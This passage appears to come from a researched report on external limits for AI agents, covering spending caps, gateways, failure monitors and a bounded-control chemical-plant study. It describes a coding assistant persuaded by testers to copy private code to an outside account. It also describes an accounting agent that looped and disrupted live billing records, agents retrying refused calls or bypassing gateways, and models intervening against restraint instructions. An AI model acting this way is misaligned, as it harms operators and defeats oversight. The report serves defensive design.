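Manheim's example is a system that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might send messages designed to make it ban innocent users. If the system detects a sudden change in the behaviour of the accounts it flags, it stops and waits for review, or leaves the new data out of its training. People can then investigate without having to work at the system's speed. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and offered no test of the idea. If a fault develops slowly, an envelope that adjusts automatically could also widen with it, as adaptive caps can.

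In a more recent paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem argues for deciding in advance where software may act alone. Ghanem accepts that some of these models work well unsupervised, and cites a 2025 contest in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help. People would keep authority over the specification, accountability for the results and the power to halt the system as a last resort. For an action limit, this would mean that people authorise the bounds and the fallback action beforehand, and the software applies them without asking.

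Ghanem's framework uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy an action should have. The table applies them to the two running examples.

| Criterion | Stopping the bidder | Turning off the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The owner misses good auctions | Spam and phishing reach users |
| Reversibility | Most goods come up for sale again | Phishing may do harm before anyone removes it |
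| Time-criticality | Losses can grow by the second | Losses grow over minutes and hours |
| Verifiability | An engineer can compare prices with another source | Someone has to read a sample of messages |
| Adversarial exposure | Low in most markets | High |

The system should stop the bidder automatically before a person reviews the alert, because stopping it is urgent, does little harm and is nearly always reversible. The right order is less clear for the filter. Unless delivered mail has fallen sharply, a person should first look at a sample of the blocked messages, with a deadline after which the fallback action starts.

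There is less reason to automate restarting than stopping. A stopped bidder places no bids, so a normal bid count doesn't show that the fault is gone. If the software restarts the bidder ten minutes after each stop while the price feed is still wrong, the bidder spends another $200 each time, or more than $1,000 an hour.

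## Limits on AI agents in use and in experiments

After each step, an AI agent's language model decides whether the task is finished and what to do next, so nobody sets the number of steps in advance. If a tool returns an error, the agent may retry, switch tools or start helper agents. Microsoft gives the example of a search task that might take three rounds or 30. Engineers can base a bidder's cap on its past hourly counts, but an agent's past counts are a poorer guide because one task may normally take five calls and the next 500.

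Costs vary even more than the number of steps, because most agents send the history of the task back to the model at every step and providers charge for each token processed. (These tokens are fragments of text, unrelated to the ones in a token bucket.) If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on. A task of 10 steps then uses 110,000 input tokens, and a task of 100 steps uses 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference but don't remove it.

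An operator can set a step limit based on past tasks. If 99% of successful tasks finish within 60 steps, a cap of 60 stops one in 100 tasks that would have succeeded. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, nearly all of them successfully, that means about ten false trips a day, too many to page an engineer for each one. But each trip stops only one task, which the software can return to whoever requested it. The software can alert an engineer when an unusually large share of the hour's tasks hit the cap, since that suggests a shared fault.

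### What operators limit

Operators usually need several limits on the same agent, because each one misses some faults.

| Limit | Fault it stops | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | A loop that never finishes | A few very expensive steps |
| Calls per tool | Heavy use of one paid service | A switch to another tool |
| Repeated identical calls | Retrying the same failed action | Retries with small changes |
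| Spending | Any expensive loop | Cheap actions that do damage, such as deleting records |
| Elapsed time | An agent that hangs | A fast loop |
| Helpers running at once | A task that keeps starting new agents | One agent in a long loop |

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The cycle budget catches a single loop, and the daily budget catches a steady excess that wouldn't show up in any single task. AWS also recommends capping tool calls separately from model spending, because each call costs money twice, first when the tool's provider charges for it and again when the model reads the result. It recommends slowing tasks down when many of them together use more than expected, and cutting off a single session if its use gets out of control.

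Limits on repeated calls are the hardest to define. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished makes identical calls and gets identical answers even though it is working properly. The operator could exempt such checks or require a minimum wait between them. Microsoft's version first adds a correction to the model's input and halts the task only if the repetition continues.

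### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, documents a case in which an AI agent at a global financial-services company got stuck in an expensive loop, with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent, which reconciled anomalies in the company's accounting ledger, came across a corrupted blank value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

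These figures imply an average of about $3.30 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. If the calls were evenly spaced and similar in cost, simple limits would have had the following effects.

| Limit on the task | Calls allowed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls, then stop | 50 | $170 |
| $1,000, then stop | 300 | $1,000 |
| 20 calls a minute, without a stop | 1,200 in an hour | $4,000 |
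| 10 minutes, then stop | 2,500 | $8,300 |

Even the loosest of these would have prevented more than 80% of the cost. A limit on identical calls might not have worked, because the agent was trying to find a correction and may have changed something each time.

The agent also disrupted live business transactions because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. A spending cap doesn't limit that damage, since even 50 calls can change 50 records, or far more if one call can change many. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, for a person or a second check to apply. A company that needs faster corrections could instead cap the number of records the agent may change per task.

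### Why the limit has to be outside the model

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write "make no more than 50 calls" in its instructions. This may help, but it relies on the model to count its calls and stop, even when it is stuck in a loop. The model may also be unable to count every call, since helper agents can run in other processes and their calls don't appear in its history.

People can also talk a model out of its instructions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's testers told a company's internal coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and the assistant copied the company's private code to that account. The network controls didn't stop the transfer because GitHub was an approved site.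 An external cap on how much code the assistant could send to outside accounts would have applied whatever the testers told it.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a common way to enforce such limits. All the agent's calls go through a gateway, a separate program that checks each call before passing it on. The agent can't see the gateway's rules or get past them by arguing.

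An agent that can run code and holds its own key for a paid service can bypass the gateway that limits its calls, so the gateway should hold the key. The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to raise the limit. The agent may treat a refused call as an ordinary error and retry, or look for another way to complete the task. Once a task reaches its limit, the gateway should therefore refuse all further calls from that task and notify the person responsible.

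### Spending controls from providers

Cloud and AI companies added several spending controls in 2026. Providers usually call a cap "hard" if it cuts off the service, even if the customer can lift it soon after.

| Control | What it limits | At the limit | When service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Spend Caps | Spending on one service in one project | Blocks new requests | Next budget period, or when someone lifts the cap |
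| AWS spend limits | Monthly spending of a project | Pauses the project | The following month |
| AgentCore rate limits | Each user's requests, tokens and connection time | Holds use at the limit | The next second or minute |

Google's older budget alerts only notified customers. Spend Caps, which became available for public testing on July 27, 2026, send alerts at 50% and 80% of the budget and block new requests at 100%, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a guide from a Google Cloud reseller. Customers who buy through a reseller can't use them. 武井 writes that a block lasts until someone lifts it by hand, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* states that service also returns when the next budget period begins.

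Google Cloud's Spend Caps cover only four services, two for AI models and two for running customers' code. Each cap applies to one service in one project. An agent that fills a database or a storage service can therefore run up charges that don't count toward any cap. When a cap trips, Google Cloud emails all the billing administrators and project owners, although an urgent alert works best when it goes to one named person.

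Email alerts are of little use against a fast loop. Suppose a company has a $10,000 cap and an agent starts spending at the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour. If Google's count is up to date, Google sends the first alert after 6 minutes and the second after less than 10, then cuts off the service at 12. The cap prevents $40,000 of the hour's charges, but it also blocks every other program that uses the same service in that project, whereas a limit on each task would have stopped only the agent.

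AWS announced its project limits in September 2026 and at first offered them to a limited number of customers. Its AgentCore service, which companies use to run agents, sets limits over much shorter periods, per second and per minute. It measures requests, tokens and connection time because a retry loop mainly uses requests, long reasoning uses tokens, and a slow research task may hold a connection open while sending little. These limits restrict the rate of use but not the total, so an agent can run all night without exceeding them. AgentCore can also total an agent's spending in a session and block the next purchase once that total reaches the budget.

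In 2026, OpenAI removed its hard spending caps for programs that call its models, then restored them on July 22, according to the software company Torii. In between, customers who had relied on the caps needed another way to stop a runaway agent. Torii also lists Anthropic, Google and AWS among the companies that introduced spending caps on products that hadn't had them.

Torii also points out that a provider can cap only what it bills. A company with a $5,000 cap at each of three providers can spend $15,000, just as ten workers with separate counters can place ten times the intended number of bids. The company's own software has to enforce any limit on total spending.

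A provider's count can also be wrong. When Google introduced a separate monthly cap for its Gemini models in March 2026, PPC Land (2026) noted that an earlier billing bug had charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they never used. A cap that counted such false charges would have cut off customers whose programs were working normally.

### TokenOps and steering before a halt

Microsoft's TokenOps is open-source software that limits what an agent spends on one task, which Microsoft calls a run. Many gateways add up spending by access key, but one run may use several keys, helpers and providers. TokenOps attaches the same run number to every call in a run and counts all the calls against one budget.

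Its main feature is that it tries to change the agent's behaviour before stopping it. With a budget of $2, it works roughly like this:

1. When spending reaches about $1.60, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model, shortens the input and tells the agent to answer with what it already has. It does this once per run.
2. Before each call, it calculates the most the call could cost. If that exceeds the remaining budget, it shortens the permitted output or halts the run.
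3. If spending reaches $2, it halts the run and refuses every later call until an operator resumes it.

Other policies cap the number of steps, the size of tool results and the number of simultaneous calls. No language model takes part in these decisions. Microsoft tries to steer a run before halting it, because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the budget was meant to prevent.

An early version of TokenOps passed all its tests despite a serious bug. Two agents worked on the same run in separate processes, and each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 on a $2 budget. Microsoft moved the count to a shared record. By default, TokenOps still checks a local copy before each call and updates the shared record afterwards, which is faster but can let simultaneous calls exceed the budget. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call.

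Microsoft tested TokenOps on 27 runs of two existing agent programs. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26. These results show that steering can save money on small tasks, but not whether the answers were as good, because Microsoft counted any run that finished within the budget as a success. An agent that would have gone over budget could, if told to answer with what it has, give a wrong answer and be counted as a success. In a separate demonstration, Microsoft gave an agent search results with text cut off and prices hidden, and the better response would have been to report that the search had failed.

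Microsoft also hasn't measured how often TokenOps halts a run that would have succeeded. An operator would need that figure to choose the budget.

### The dispute over hard caps by default

In October 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison argued that every service with usage-based charges should have a hard spending cap by default, because coding agents make it easy for anyone to launch programs that cost money (Willison 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). A warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep while the program spends thousands of dollars. Customers who accept that risk could tick a clearly worded box to remove the cap. Willison would also like agents to recommend services that have caps and to warn inexperienced users about those that don't.

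The main objection to spending caps, which Willison acknowledges, is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. Willison expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, but that depends on the business. If an online shop earns $5,000 an hour and nobody lifts the cap for three hours, the outage costs $15,000 in lost sales. Usage also rises when a product becomes popular, so a cap can shut down the shop when demand is highest. An attacker could also cause an outage by sending enough requests to use up the budget.

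The objection is weak for a personal project, where a few hours of errors do almost no harm but a large bill could be ruinous. The default matters most for customers who never look at the setting. A cap may cause them an outage, but they then learn that it exists and can change it, whereas their losses have no upper limit without one. This favours Willison's proposal for new accounts. Imposing caps on existing businesses without asking would probably cause many avoidable outages.

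The size of the cap also affects the dispute. A business that normally spends $2,000 a month could set a monthly cap of $10,000, to leave room for busy months, and put much tighter limits on each agent task. Most runaways would then end with one stopped task, and the monthly cap would matter only if the task limits failed.

### Learning when an agent is failing

A limit on steps stops long tasks that would have succeeded along with hopeless ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, tried to tell the two apart by learning which behaviour predicts failure. They ran an agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. They learned rules from 180 of the runs and tested them on the other 120.

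In the first of the method's two stages, a search program combines simple conditions, such as "the agent repeated an action" or "a tool returned an error", into rules that hold more often in failing runs. It chose from 5,356 conditions and produced seven rules. Together they form a monitor, which fires at a step if any of the rules holds.

The second stage decides when the monitor has fired often enough to stop a new run. The software keeps a score that starts at 1. With the settings in the experiment, the score rises by about 6.5% at each step where the monitor fires and falls by about 23% at each step where it doesn't. The software stops the run if the score reaches 100, but never before step 50. If the monitor fires at every step, the score reaches 100 in 73 steps. If it fires at a steady 90% of steps, the score takes about 150 steps, and at 80% it never reaches 100. A few errors or repeated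 actions therefore don't stop a run.

The guarantee comes from treating the score as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets at each step that the monitor will fire, at odds that are fair if it fires 78% of the time. In a successful run where the chance of firing is 78% or less at every step, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so the probability of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the chance is higher at some steps, as long as the average up to each step stays below 78%.

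Some successful runs will break that condition, and the rules come from a limited sample, so the full guarantee adds an allowance for both. If the allowance is 2%, for example, the chance of stopping a successful run is at most 3%. The guarantee has a confidence level, because an unlucky training sample can produce bad rules. It also depends on two main assumptions:

- New successful runs must be statistically interchangeable with the successful runs in the training data, and new failing runs with the old failing ones. The proportion of failures may change. A new model or a new set of tools would probably violate this assumption.
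- Replacing some of the training runs must rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. Chen and colleagues call this stability.

The guarantee is weak because the sample had only 34 successful training runs. Even with perfect stability, the simplified formula gives an allowance of about 34% at 90% confidence. Reducing the allowance to 15% would take about 800 successful runs.

In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and it cut token use by 34%. The agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22, but used 24% fewer tokens per solved task. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate of false stops could plausibly be from 3% to 35%. Chen and colleagues compared the monitor with letting every run continue, so the result doesn't show how much a plain step limit would have saved.

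The benefit also depends on how often the agent fails. This agent failed at 82% of its tasks. If a better agent solved 108 of 120 tasks and the monitor had the same error rates, the monitor would stop about 15 successful runs and only four failing ones. For the same reason, most trips of a spam filter's cap are false alarms when real faults are rare.

### Bounded control of a simulated chemical plant

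*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a different kind of restriction, which limits the model to certain actions. The experiment used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant, in which ordinary controllers ran the valves. When something went wrong, a language model could adjust nine of the controllers' targets within fixed bounds, switch on two ready-made control features, start one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing.

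Separate software also limited the model to 12 decisions in 48 simulated hours, at least 15 minutes apart, and rejected changes that were too large. It simulated the next six hours and rejected any action forecast to make a shutdown more likely or bring the plant too close to its limits. Independently of the model and this software, the plant shut down if pressure, temperature or the amount of liquid in a vessel passed an emergency limit, which the model couldn't change.

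Alhazmi ran 156 episodes, 39 with each of four model set-ups, and the plant reached an emergency limit in three of these episodes. With only its basic controllers, it did so in 15 of 39. But the plant had no emergency shutdowns in 39 episodes with a full set of conventional controls, and none with a simple table of rules. It also produced more with the conventional controls than with any of the models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the plant needed a language model.

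It does provide evidence against relying on instructions. In 60 episodes, the right decision was to leave the plant alone. The instructions told the models to show restraint, and the models had an exact forecast of the next six hours if they did nothing, but they still intervened in 40 episodes. Most of these interventions didn't cause a shutdown, but one did. GLM-5.2 misread a disturbance that would have corrected itself and took five actions in under six hours. The checks accepted each action, but together the actions set off a slow swing that drained a vessel and shut down the plant about seven hours after the last one.

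This is a weakness of any limit that applies to each action separately. The cap of 12 decisions was also too loose to help, since the models averaged only two to four actions per episode. A cap on the total change to the targets over a day might have stopped the sequence, though it could also have blocked a real rescue.

The checks made no measurable difference for the main model, Claude Sonnet 5 at its high reasoning setting. It avoided a shutdown in all 39 episodes with the checks and in all 39 after Alhazmi removed them. The checks had rejected only three of the model's 468 decisions. The restricted list of actions may have been enough protection by itself, particularly because it included control features known to fix the tested problems.

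Alhazmi recommends software that blocks any intervention while the forecast shows the plant staying within its limits. In a small trial on four scenarios, a cautious version of this rule reduced the share of time the model ran the plant itself from 100% to 41%, with control handed to an operator for the rest. So a rule strict enough to prevent needless actions may also leave much of the work to people.

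Neither experiment included the people who would take over. Chen and colleagues ended the runs that their monitor stopped, and Alhazmi simulated only the handover to operators. Neither experiment tested the limits against an attacker who tries to trigger or avoid them, or against a loop as fast as the accounting agent's. Neither measured how false trips and losses change as a cap on actions gets tighter. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, found a similar imbalance in the evidence. It was fairly strong for agents that search records and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change live systems.
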